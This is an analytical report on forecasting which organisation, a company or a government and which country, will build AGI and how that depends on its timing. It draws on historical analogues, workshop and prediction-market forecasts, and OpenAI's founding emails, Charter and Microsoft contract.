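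The officials' pessimism was probably not a self-fulfilling forecast, because by early 1942 it was too late for a large budget to prove them wrong. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, with a great deal of luck, if it had begun an aggressive project by about mid-1940. At that time, Germany had just defeated France and its leaders saw no need for such a weapon.

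In both countries, the decision depended on whether the bomb was expected before a deadline. A bomb expected in 1944 was worth paying for if the war would still be going on and the country could wait that long for help. AI companies also have deadlines, such as the date when their money runs out, so two companies with the same AGI timeline may invest very differently.

The Americans did not know that the German army had given up on building a bomb. In May 1942, Conant thought the Germans might be some distance ahead, but Peierls read German physics journals during the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the American bomb laboratory, noticed a German paper which suggested that its authors were far behind, though he warned that it might be a deception. By then the American project was too large for anyone to stop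 it over a hint in a journal. The United States had spent two years racing a rival that was no longer trying, and this mistake made the first bomb arrive sooner.

### A company enters the genome race

In the third case, a new builder changed the date. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read all the DNA in a human cell, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years. Days later the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the public work, greatly increased its funding.

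That autumn the public project published a new five-year plan that moved the finish from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 its leaders moved the deadline for the draft up to the spring of 2000. Celera and the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared the sequence finished in April 2003.

The established builder spent more when a new rival appeared, as firms do in Lee and Wilde's patent-race model. The rival's stated date may have mattered as much as its existence, since a company that promised a genome in fifteen years would have caused little alarm.

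Celera probably brought the finished sequence forward by at most the two years between the old target and the new one, since some of the speed-up would have happened without a race. The previous plan ended in 1998, so a new one was due anyway. Sequencing machines were also improving quickly, and Perkin-Elmer sold its latest model to both sides.

Competition also led the two sides to race for a draft instead of a finished sequence. The draft of 2000 had many gaps and errors, and the public project needed almost three more years to finish the sequence. AI companies in a close race could likewise announce AGI early by choosing an easier definition. Celera also used the public project's data, which anyone could download, to help assemble its own sequence. This made entry cheaper, much as published model weights do for AI companies today.

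Historians write about these cases partly because the expected date and the builder affected each other, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often that happens. We also can't use them to estimate how often governments build important technologies, which would require a list of technologies that weren't chosen for their good stories.

### How often governments build new technology

Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of 27.5 important technologies from 1880 to 2023. The US government controlled 7.7 of them, or 28%, where control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The 7.7 is not a whole number because some technologies had several developers. The electronic computer, for example, counts as one-third government-controlled.

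The percentage varies with the circumstances:

| Technologies | Number | Under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| From periods of war or cold war | 15.5 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 19% |
| High-cost | 8 | 38% |
| Low- or medium-cost | 19.5 | 24% |

A technology is high-cost if its final developer spent more than about a billion dollars, adjusted for the size of the economy. AGI will probably be high-cost. Counting each high-cost case three times raises the overall figure from 28% to 31%.

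The figures for war and peace also provide a way to put a timeline into a forecast of the builder. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the chance of general AI within ten years stood at 56% when a researcher made this calculation, which left 44% for later dates or never. In a peaceful scenario, the next ten years are all at peace, so the chance of government control is 19%. After that, 80% of years are peaceful, which gives $0.8 \times 19\% + 0.2 \times 35\% = 22.2\%$. Weighting the two periods by the Metaculus forecast gives

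$$0.56 \times 19\% + 0.44 \times 22.2\% = 20.4\%.$$

In the other scenario, the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, and 70% of the years after that are peaceful. The later figure is then 23.8%, and the result is

$$0.56 \times 35\% + 0.44 \times 23.8\% = 30.1\%.$$

A shorter timeline can raise or lower the chance of government control, depending on the scenario. Suppose the chance of AGI within ten years is 90% instead of 20%. In the cold-war scenario, this raises the chance of government control from 26% to 34%, because AGI is more likely to arrive while the two countries are still hostile. In the peaceful scenario, it lowers the chance from 22% to 19%.

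This calculation leaves out the time a government needs to get started. Even in wartime, eleven months passed between the MAUD report and Roosevelt's approval of full-scale production, and the first test came three years after that. If AGI arrives in 2027, a cold war would give the government a strong motive to build it but very little time, so the cold-war figure is probably too high for the earliest dates.

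The samples are also too small for precise estimates. The gap between war and peace is about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17, so chance could easily have produced it. The war category covers most of the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War, so something else about that period might explain the difference. Only three high-cost technologies were under government control. If one of them were reclassified as private, the government-controlled share of high-cost technologies would fall from 38% to 25%, almost the same as the share for cheaper technologies.

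People also disagree about what belongs on the list and who controlled each item. One critic objected that it mixes broad fields, such as nanotechnology, with single experiments on viruses. It omits the gene-editing method CRISPR. The critic also noted that academics invented neural networks with little government involvement, so a list based on original inventors would have to count AI as private, whoever builds AGI. The answer depends on which stage of a technology's development corresponds to the first AGI, which nobody knows yet.

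### Which technologies resemble AGI

Another approach is to pick a *reference class*, a set of past cases that share some important feature with AGI. The organisers of a 2025 forecasting workshop did this with 35 American innovations in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They counted a project as government-led only if the government controlled its development and acquired the result.

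| Reference class | Government-led | Why AGI might belong |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It would affect many industries |
| Ambitious science projects | 63% | It is difficult, and researchers are openly trying to build it |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It could do both good and harm |
| Megaprojects | 78% | It may be extremely expensive |
| Past AI developments | 23% | It would build on them |

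AGI fits all five classes, and their figures range from 23% to 78%. A forecaster who gives past AI three times the weight of megaprojects, and ignores the other classes, gets 37%. Reversing those weights gives 64%. The choice of class can therefore affect the forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about the government's current plans.

The organisers also gave participants a tool that combines the classes. It estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that a project is government-led, then applies those effects to a new technology. With equal weights, the result is 59%, but the 90% interval runs from 21% to 88%, so the data rule out very little. The 59% is higher than the five percentages' simple average of 52% because the tool estimates the effects of all the features together.

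The 59% and 28% figures differ partly because the workshop's data exclude technologies developed outside the US or by several countries together. The organisers left out the car and the Human Genome Project, for example, while Anderson-Samways's list includes the car as a case without US government control. The workshop's figure therefore applies only if an American builder succeeds. If the chance of that is 80%, 59% becomes 47%. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of technologies and different definitions of control.

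The megaproject class needs the most caution. It consists of projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP, which few private companies could have paid for in the past. Today that threshold is about $30 billion, less than even the chip-rental firm CoreWeave plans to spend in 2026, so high cost is no longer much of a reason to expect a government to be in charge.

The best reference class may also depend on the date. If AGI arrives by 2028, it will probably be the next in a series of models from the same companies, and past AI is the closest comparison. If it takes until the 2040s and needs more money than companies can raise, it will look more like a megaproject. If so, a forecaster should use different base rates for different dates instead of a single average. After seeing these data, eight of the workshop's eleven participants raised their estimates of the probability of a government-led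 project, but their final average was only 34%.

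## Surveys, workshops and markets: forecasts of the builder at different dates

Historical frequencies don't reflect today's companies, chips or politics. Forecasters can try to weigh all of these. Some have given probabilities for who will build AGI, but fewer have said how those probabilities depend on when it is built.

### A forecast from 2022, split at 2030

Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), made an early forecast of who would build AGI at different dates. For AGI arriving before 2030, he gave an 85% chance that the builder would be an organisation already trying to build it in December 2022. For a later arrival, he gave an 80% chance that some governments would be in the race and a 90% chance that more companies would be.

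He favoured the incumbents because they rely on internal software and tricks built up over years, and he doubted that anyone starting from scratch could match this expertise within a couple of years. That left fewer than 15 companies. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely, then the big technology companies, then recent start-ups such as Cohere and Inflection. Start-ups whose founders had led teams at the top laboratories already had the expertise, but he expected most of them to lack money and compute.

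Governments would need time to see how powerful AGI could be, and then to catch up. Campos worried that public warnings could shorten this delay, because it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful. He therefore advised people with short timelines not to publicise the risk widely, though he was only 60% confident in this advice.

He was 85% confident that China is *more likely* to lead after 2030 than before, which would be true even if its chance rose only from 1% to 2%. He also gave China a 35% chance of catching up with Western companies by 2035, which is a more informative estimate. He thought that the American export controls, then two months old, might make catching up much harder, but that China would also try harder than ever to make its own chips.

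A commenter on the post, alexrjl, objected that nobody should plan around a single date when the uncertainty is so large. If the median moves by two years, the probability that AGI arrives before any given year changes by only a few percentage points. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution, but thought this too demanding for individuals, who would do better to pick a deadline for solving their part of the problem.

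The objection applies to forecasts of the builder, which can depend heavily on whether AGI arrives early or late but change little when a timeline shifts slightly. Suppose the 2022 incumbents have an 85% chance of building AGI if it arrives before 2030 and a 50% chance if it arrives later (Campos gave no figure for later dates). Someone who puts 40% on AGI before 2030 should give the incumbents 64% overall. If new evidence raises that 40% to 45%, the incumbents' overall chance rises by less than two points.

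It is too early to judge the 85% estimate, but the evidence so far mostly supports it. The three companies that have held the record for the best model since March 2023 were all already operating when Campos wrote. His ranking was less accurate, since it leaves out Anthropic, one of the three. As of the end of 2025, the largest known training run was by xAI, which Elon Musk founded the year after Campos wrote, so a rich newcomer can apparently catch up on compute faster than Campos's argument implies.

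His forecast for China depends on what counts as catching up. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites the claim in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the performance gap has effectively closed, and adds that Chinese models have reached the top five on broad leaderboards. But none has topped a major leaderboard, and Epoch AI still finds an average lag of seven months.

### The United States and China in 2027, 2035 and 2045

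In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill consider what the world would look like if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race to AGI at 95% in the 2027 case, 80% in the 2035 case and 50% in the 2045 case.

Taylor instead estimates the chance that each country gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. She suggests 10% for China and 85% for the United States in 2027, 30% and 55% in 2035, and 50% and 35% in 2045. The remaining 5–15% covers cases where neither country gains one. If one of them does, the implied chance that it is China is 11% in 2027, 35% in 2035 and 59% in 2045. These are all higher than MacAskill's 5%, 20% and 50%, but the two sets need not match, because a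 country could win the race without coming to dominate the others.

They expect China's chances to improve partly because it may learn to make advanced chips at home. They also think that if AI research is automated late, further progress will depend more on producing chips in huge numbers, and China may be able to expand its factories faster than the United States.

MacAskill's estimates can be turned around to show what news about the builder would reveal about the date. Give the three dates equal weight and suppose someone learns only that China won. The equal weights cancel, so the probability of the latest date is

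$$P(2045 \mid \text{China}) = \frac{0.50}{0.05 + 0.20 + 0.50} = 67\%.$$

| Automated AI research by the end of | Before the news | If China won | If the US won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 33% | 7% | 42% |
| 2035 | 33% | 27% | 36% |
| 2045 | 33% | 67% | 22% |

The average date for AGI is five and a half years later than the overall average if China builds it first, and less than two years earlier if the United States does. The shift is larger for China because a Chinese win is less likely, with an overall chance of 25%.

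The equal weights were chosen for convenience. Someone with shorter timelines might put 50% on 2027, 30% on 2035 and 20% on 2045. Learning of a Chinese victory would then raise their probability for 2045 from 20% to 54% and lower that for 2027 from 50% to 14%. Applying the equal weights to Taylor's figures for China gives 56% for 2045 and 11% for 2027. In each case, the news makes 2027 improbable and 2045 the most likely of the three dates. As with the invented government example at the start, this doesn't mean that Chinese involvement would delay AGI.

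These numbers are rough guesses. Taylor and MacAskill call their piece a "rough research note" and are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They made the estimates for a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose simplifying assumptions they consider too strong. They also worked together, so their broad agreement adds little evidence beyond what either person's estimates would provide alone.

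The exercise still changed their minds. They were asking which arrival date for AGI would be best for the long-run future, assuming AI doesn't take over. At first they thought a later date was probably better, because worlds where AGI comes soon seemed so chaotic. But they think extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China gains a decisive advantage, and they had not fully appreciated how much more likely that advantage becomes at later dates. After accounting for this, they ranked 2035 ahead of 2045, though they say their estimates on another day could have put 2027 first.

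Forethought describes how the likely builder within the United States depends on when AGI arrives, but gives no probabilities. If AGI arrives in 2027, the builder would very likely be one of the current front-runners. By 2035, other companies or a government project could have overtaken them, and government control becomes more likely the later AGI arrives.

### A workshop on the American government

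The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked directly about government control in its 2025 workshop, whose historical data the previous section described. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines AIR-10 as a system that makes the research of leading AI teams ten times faster. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which were which. Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build AIR-10, assuming it is first built in the United States by the end of 2035.

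The organisers invited 26 people, and 11 took part in a three-hour online session. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

The organisers used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each participant first made a forecast privately and gave reasons. Everyone then saw the others' forecasts under pseudonyms, studied the historical data, discussed their disagreements and revised their numbers. The organisers averaged the final forecasts and didn't ask for a consensus, because they thought a consensus would give a false sense of certainty on such a hard question.

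The average was 34%, with forecasters at 28% and policy experts at 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, this range ran from 11% to 61%. Discussion changed few minds, and first estimates closely predicted final ones.

They divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
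|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
| The government legally compels one company to build it | 3% |

The first two forms make up 23 of the 34 points. Coordinating several laboratories came first partly because the government may not want to pick a winner. Participants also expected the government to prefer less coercive arrangements that let it draw on private companies' staff. So even in a government-led project, people who now work at companies such as OpenAI or Google would probably do much of the work. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a successful government-led project.

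The main argument for a government-led project was national security, especially if China seemed close to matching American AI. Four people thought the government would rather support private companies than replace them. Three thought it would more likely acquire a system after somebody else had built it, which would not count as a government-led project under the workshop's definition.

Four participants thought that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could act. One added that a system for speeding up research might attract less attention from officials than a later milestone would. The organisers concluded that the date also affects the form of the project, because a government would have to use private staff unless AIR-10 arrived late enough for it to build up its own.

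The workshop's question covers every date up to 2035, so its answer doesn't show how large this effect is. One participant might have answered 34% because they thought that figure applied to every date. Another might have reached 34% by thinking 20% for the first half of the period and 48% for the second, with AGI equally likely to arrive in either half. If new evidence then convinced both that there was an 80% chance of AGI arriving in the first half, the first participant would still say 34%, but the second should drop to 26%. Timelines have shortened since the workshop, so its average may now be too high, even if nothing has changed in the US government.

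### What the forecasting sites show

In late October 2026, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, was November 2030. Users gave its developers an 87% chance of belonging to a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance of being part of a government project.

Metaculus has also asked *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). In November 2025, forecasters gave Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, a 35% chance, OpenAI 21% and Anthropic 18%. By June 2026, Anthropic had moved into second place with 26%, behind Alphabet at 33% and ahead of OpenAI at 22%, according to the sidebar of Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*

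These forecasts have no dates attached, but combining them with the site's timeline sets limits on what a consistent forecaster could believe about early and late arrivals. In June the median date was December 2032, so half the probability lay on each side of it. The three companies together had 81%. Even if they were certain to build AGI whenever it arrived before the median, their chance after it would have to be at least

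$$\frac{0.81 - 0.5}{0.5} = 62\%.$$

Anyone who accepts both forecasts must therefore believe that today's leaders will probably win even if AGI takes until the mid-2030s or later. Neither Campos nor Forethought expressed that much confidence in the incumbents. The median date of November 2030 and a government's overall chance of 11% also imply that a government's chance is at most 22% if AGI arrives after that date, and it reaches 22% only if governments have no chance before then.

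This calculation's weakness is that few people made both forecasts. About 1,900 have forecast the date of AGI, but only 78 had forecast the builder by June. The estimates on some of the smaller questions may also be out of date. On Metaculus' question about a government project (2021), the estimate was 10% in October 2024, with 90 forecasters, and 11% two years later, with 97. Most of them may not have returned to reconsider.

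Metaculus users do expect some kind of government effort. The median answer to Anthony's (2020) question, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, was November 2027 in a copy from October 2025 and February 2028 a year later. The later date is nearly three years before the median date for AGI. This is compatible with an 11% chance that a government builds AGI, because a project that starts in 2028 could easily lose to companies that have been working for a decade.

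Bettors on Kalshi, an exchange for real-money bets on future events, seem to expect more government control. In March 2026, they put the chance that the US government takes operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 at 37%, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project before 2030?* (2026). Octagon AI later reported 40%. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 20% chance on *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025).

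The different deadlines don't explain this gap. Spread evenly over the time remaining, Kalshi's 40% is about 14% a year and Metaculus's 20% is about 7%. The forecasts come from different months, and events in between may have raised the risk. The Kalshi price also deserves little weight, because Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts traded, each paying a dollar to whoever is right. A single bettor with a few hundred dollars could have moved the price.

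### Why the numbers don't compare

The forecasts of government involvement range from 9% to 40%, but they are answers to different questions. Two come from Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) and *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold.

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop, 2025 | A US government-led project builds AIR-10, if someone in the US builds it by 2035 | 34% |
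| Metaculus, October 2026 | The group that develops the first AGI is part of a government project | 11% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | A government develops the first transformative AI | 15% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | A government reveals human-level AGI first, or has made the most progress if nobody has it by 2030 | 9% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The US government takes control of a US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% |
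| Kalshi, 2026 | The US government takes operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% |

The last two forecasts are about government takeovers of companies, not about who builds AGI. Taking over a small robotics company could count, and so could taking over OpenAI the year after it built AGI. A government laboratory could also build AGI without the government taking over any company.

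If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the Manifold market pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so a bettor who expects a government to build AGI in 2040 has no reason to bet on a government. OpenAI led that market at 29%, while The Information reported that two other Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind.

The workshop's 34% applies only if an American builder succeeds by 2035. If that builder has an 80–95% chance of beating foreign rivals, the chance of a US government-led project is 27–32%, still more than twice the Metaculus figure of 11%, which covers governments everywhere. Some of the difference may come from what counts as a government project. The workshop's definition can include a company's work under government contract, which other forecasters might call a private project. Excluding the two most company-based forms would lower the workshop's figure from 34% to 11%, though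 the match with Metaculus is probably a coincidence.

The AI capability being forecast also matters. AIR-10 could exist some time before AGI, which would leave a government less time to get involved. By itself, this should make the workshop's figure lower than a forecast for AGI, yet it is higher. Definitions alone may not explain the higher figure. The historical data, which led most participants to raise their estimates, may also have contributed.

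### The question to ask

Each of these forecasts covers only part of the *joint distribution*, which gives a probability for every combination of builder and date. Taylor and MacAskill come closest, but they consider only three dates and two countries. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel when AGI will arrive. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, it also asked about company valuations and the building of data centres. A question about who will build AGI would fit well with these.

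A good version would be: "What is the probability that AGI first arrives in each of these periods, and that each of these builders is responsible?" The periods might be before 2029, 2029–2032, 2033–2040 and after 2040, with a separate answer for never. The builders might be:

- OpenAI, Google or Anthropic
- another American company that exists today
- an American company founded later
- a US government-led project
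- a Chinese company
- a Chinese government-led project
- anyone else

This makes 29 probabilities, which must add up to 100%. Few people could fill in such a table directly, but forecasters could first give their timeline and then divide each period among the builders. Multiplying each period's probability by each builder's share gives the table, and adding up a row or column gives the usual forecast of the date or the builder.

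The instructions would have to cover ambiguous cases. For example, a project at OpenAI should count as the government's if it meets the definition of a government-led project. The list of incumbent companies should also stay fixed when the organisers repeat the survey. Otherwise a start-up that joined the leaders in 2028 would count as an incumbent from then on, and the incumbents' chances would look more stable than they were.

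A complete table would still not show what causes what. To find out whether a larger Chinese budget would bring AGI forward, the organisers would need to ask how the timeline would change if China doubled its spending tomorrow and nothing else had changed beforehand. An ordinary conditional question can't isolate that effect. On Metaculus' *Date of Artificial General Intelligence*, 15 forecasters gave a median of May 2030 if three AI laboratories constrained their models' capabilities before 2026, and April 2028 if they did not. The two-year difference could be the effect of the constraints, or it could reflect a belief that laboratories would accept constraints only if AGI were further away.

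The laboratories did not constrain capabilities, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and its accuracy will never be known. Most of a joint distribution over dates and builders can't be scored either, because AGI will arrive for the first time in only one period and from one builder. The organisers could partly make up for this by also asking the same people which companies will have the best model in each of the next few years. Those answers can be scored, and would show who is good at predicting how quickly leaders are overtaken.

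## Company records: how beliefs about the date led firms to enter, raise money and change course

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it for becoming a for-profit business. The lawsuit revealed private emails in which the founders discussed when AGI might arrive and how much money they would need. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines emails from the court documents with others that OpenAI published. Both sides had reasons to release what suited them, and some passages are redacted. Still, the emails are better evidence of what the founders believed than their statements to the press while they were seeking investors.

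### OpenAI's founding and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did. If so, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known company trying to build AGI. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers and hold its technology through a nonprofit.

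He gave no date. He and Musk must have thought AGI was near enough to be worth the trouble, but their emails from 2015 are about who would build it. Their beliefs about that led them to start a new AI developer, and the date they expected was at most a secondary reason.

The first estimate of timing comes from February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch. Musk thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He wanted OpenAI to work with more urgency, and a few days later he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind would beat them unless they offered researchers more money. Altman had heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Bidding for the same few people, like outbidding a rival for chips, probably did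 more to change who might build AGI than to bring it closer.

Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, was in less of a hurry. He wrote to Musk that nobody could build AGI yet because key ideas were missing. He said that such ideas come from top people, and that large computer clusters help but matter less. A nonprofit could afford a project that depended more on people than on computers.

### Why OpenAI turned to investors

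By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about computers. Researchers had learned to link hundreds of processors to run a single experiment, and he now thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. To stay competitive, a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

In July he sent Musk and Brockman a memo called "The business of building AGI". He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years, which made 2023–2025 the earliest date. He thought the hardware could cost less than $10 billion in total. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million plus $5–6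 million in running costs.

Within a day, Brockman reported that Musk agreed a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. A week later, Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Brockman replied by proposing that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a company with its own hardware from 2018, and later become a government project, for which he wrote two question marks in place of a date. By late August, he and Sutskever were thinking of raising $200 million to $1 billion initially.

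The negotiations failed in September because Musk wanted control. Brockman kept talking to possible backers, and in January 2018 he reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. He said those people had some interest in donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

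Brockman's report is direct evidence that a near date attracts money. It's harder to show that the near date caused OpenAI to change its structure, because competition with Google might have been reason enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, argued for a richer funding source without mentioning a date. He guessed that DeepMind might be costing half a billion dollars a year, which Google's parent company could easily cover from profits of about $20 billion. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Donations would probably have fallen short even if everyone had expected AGI in 2050, but OpenAI would have had more time to find another source.

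Personal gain also played some part. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in September 2017 that the thought of a financial return within two or three years had influenced them. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that evidence at the 2026 trial included a November 2017 journal entry in which Brockman doubted that OpenAI could honestly claim to be committed to a nonprofit. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't show which motive mattered most. OpenAI maintains in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk himself agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017.

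Sutskever's dates for AGI have passed without it, and $10 billion is now less than Amazon spends in a month on data centres and other capital. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020. Like ICI's date for the atomic bomb, his forecast was wrong but helped to raise money.

### Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

OpenAI's staff and founders started several of its rivals. Dario Amodei and other former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI.

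These founders' private expectations are harder to establish. By early 2025 they were publicly predicting near dates. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 and Musk's expectation that AI would probably exceed people at every cognitive task within ten years. But they made these statements after founding their companies, so the statements can't show why they founded them. Musk also had a quarrel with OpenAI. Five months before he started xAI, he wrote to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch", since he had provided most of its early funding.

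xAI is the best recent test of how quickly a newcomer can catch up. It took the lead in training compute with Grok 3 less than two years after its start, about the time Campos had thought too short for anyone starting from scratch.

Better models did not follow as quickly. After three and a half years, xAI had not held the record for the best model. Anthropic took the record after about three years, with less compute but with people who had already built leading models together.

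Few entrants could repeat even the first part, because Musk was the richest person in the world and xAI started when the largest clusters cost a small fraction of what they do now. Two years is closer to a minimum than an average, so a company starting in late 2026 would probably not be ready if AGI arrived in 2028.

Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI's owner, SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity through terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The bill should reach $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, or about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole computing budget in the third quarter. Musk entered AI to keep Google from building AGI alone, but his data centres may now help Anthropic build it more than they help xAI.

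### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI also promised in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The purpose was to prevent a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety. When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it repeated that it would merge with such a project even if its investors got nothing. Investors had to sign an agreement putting the Charter ahead of their returns.

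The trigger has a flaw that the competing-risks model makes visible. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a hazard rate of 40% a year. Taken alone, a rival has a

$$1 - e^{-0.4 \times 2} = 55\%$$

chance of building AGI within two years, which is enough for the trigger. But its chance of being the *first* to do so is only

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 - e^{-1.2 \times 2}\right) = 30\%,$$

which is not. If "success" means being first, no company in an even three-way race can ever reach 50%, so the promise would fail in exactly the kind of race it was written to prevent. If success means building AGI at any point in those two years, both rivals qualify at once, and so does OpenAI.

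OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is close and whether it is safety-conscious, so it can avoid the obligation by believing it will build AGI first. It would also give up more by keeping the promise now. In 2019 the new company had about 100 employees, and by early 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The Charter's text hadn't changed since at least March 2019, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. But OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, even though Amodei had publicly given a date of 2026 or 2027.

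### The contract that would have ended at AGI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI contained a more enforceable condition. From 2019, Microsoft had the right to sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", but its commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep AGI under the nonprofit's control, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that OpenAI had reached it.

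They therefore needed a test, since the Charter's definition of AGI, based on most economically valuable work, leaves plenty to argue about. Willison traces how the contract changed:

| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's rights cover only technology that comes before AGI |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
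| April 2026 | The AGI condition disappears, and Microsoft has a licence through 2032 |

The profit test made the contract's AGI date depend on profit instead of technical capability. A system could do nearly all intellectual work and still fail the test if competition kept prices low. The panel made capability the criterion again, but Microsoft's rights to research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

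Under the latest terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as OpenAI (2026) puts it. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in return. A person familiar with the company's thinking said Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

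This suggests that Microsoft took the risk seriously enough to give something up to remove it. It doesn't show that Microsoft expected AGI soon, because even a disputed announcement of AGI would have been expensive. OpenAI also wanted to sell through Amazon, and Microsoft had considered suing over that, so the two companies had other reasons to renegotiate.

The date still matters under the new contract, because Microsoft can sell AGI that OpenAI builds in 2031 but will need a new agreement to sell AGI built in 2034. OpenAI has also begun withholding its latest research methods from Microsoft, except those Microsoft needs to sell its products, so Microsoft could have a licence to AGI without knowing how to build the next version.

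### Ordering chips before the date is known

A company that expects AGI in 2028 has to reserve chips and data centres years in advance. If AGI comes later than expected, the company has to pay for capacity that nobody needs yet, and if AGI comes sooner, a rival may have the chips.

A simple rule shows how a timeline turns into an order. A company pays $c$ for a unit of computing capacity whether or not it's used, and earns $r$ from it if there is demand. With a probability $p$ of that demand, the unit is worth ordering if

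$$p\,r \ge c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \ge \frac{c}{r}.$$

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If extra capacity has the same ratio of cost to revenue, Anthropic should order more when it's at least 55% sure of the demand. A company that puts the chance of very capable AI by the delivery date at 70% might place the order, while one that puts it at 40% would not. If AI then advances quickly, the more optimistic company will have the chips to build AGI.

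The real threshold could be higher or lower than 55%. A bad enough mistake would end the company, which is a reason for caution. But ordering too little compute could mean losing to a competitor, and Anthropic uses some of what it orders for research that brings in no immediate revenue.

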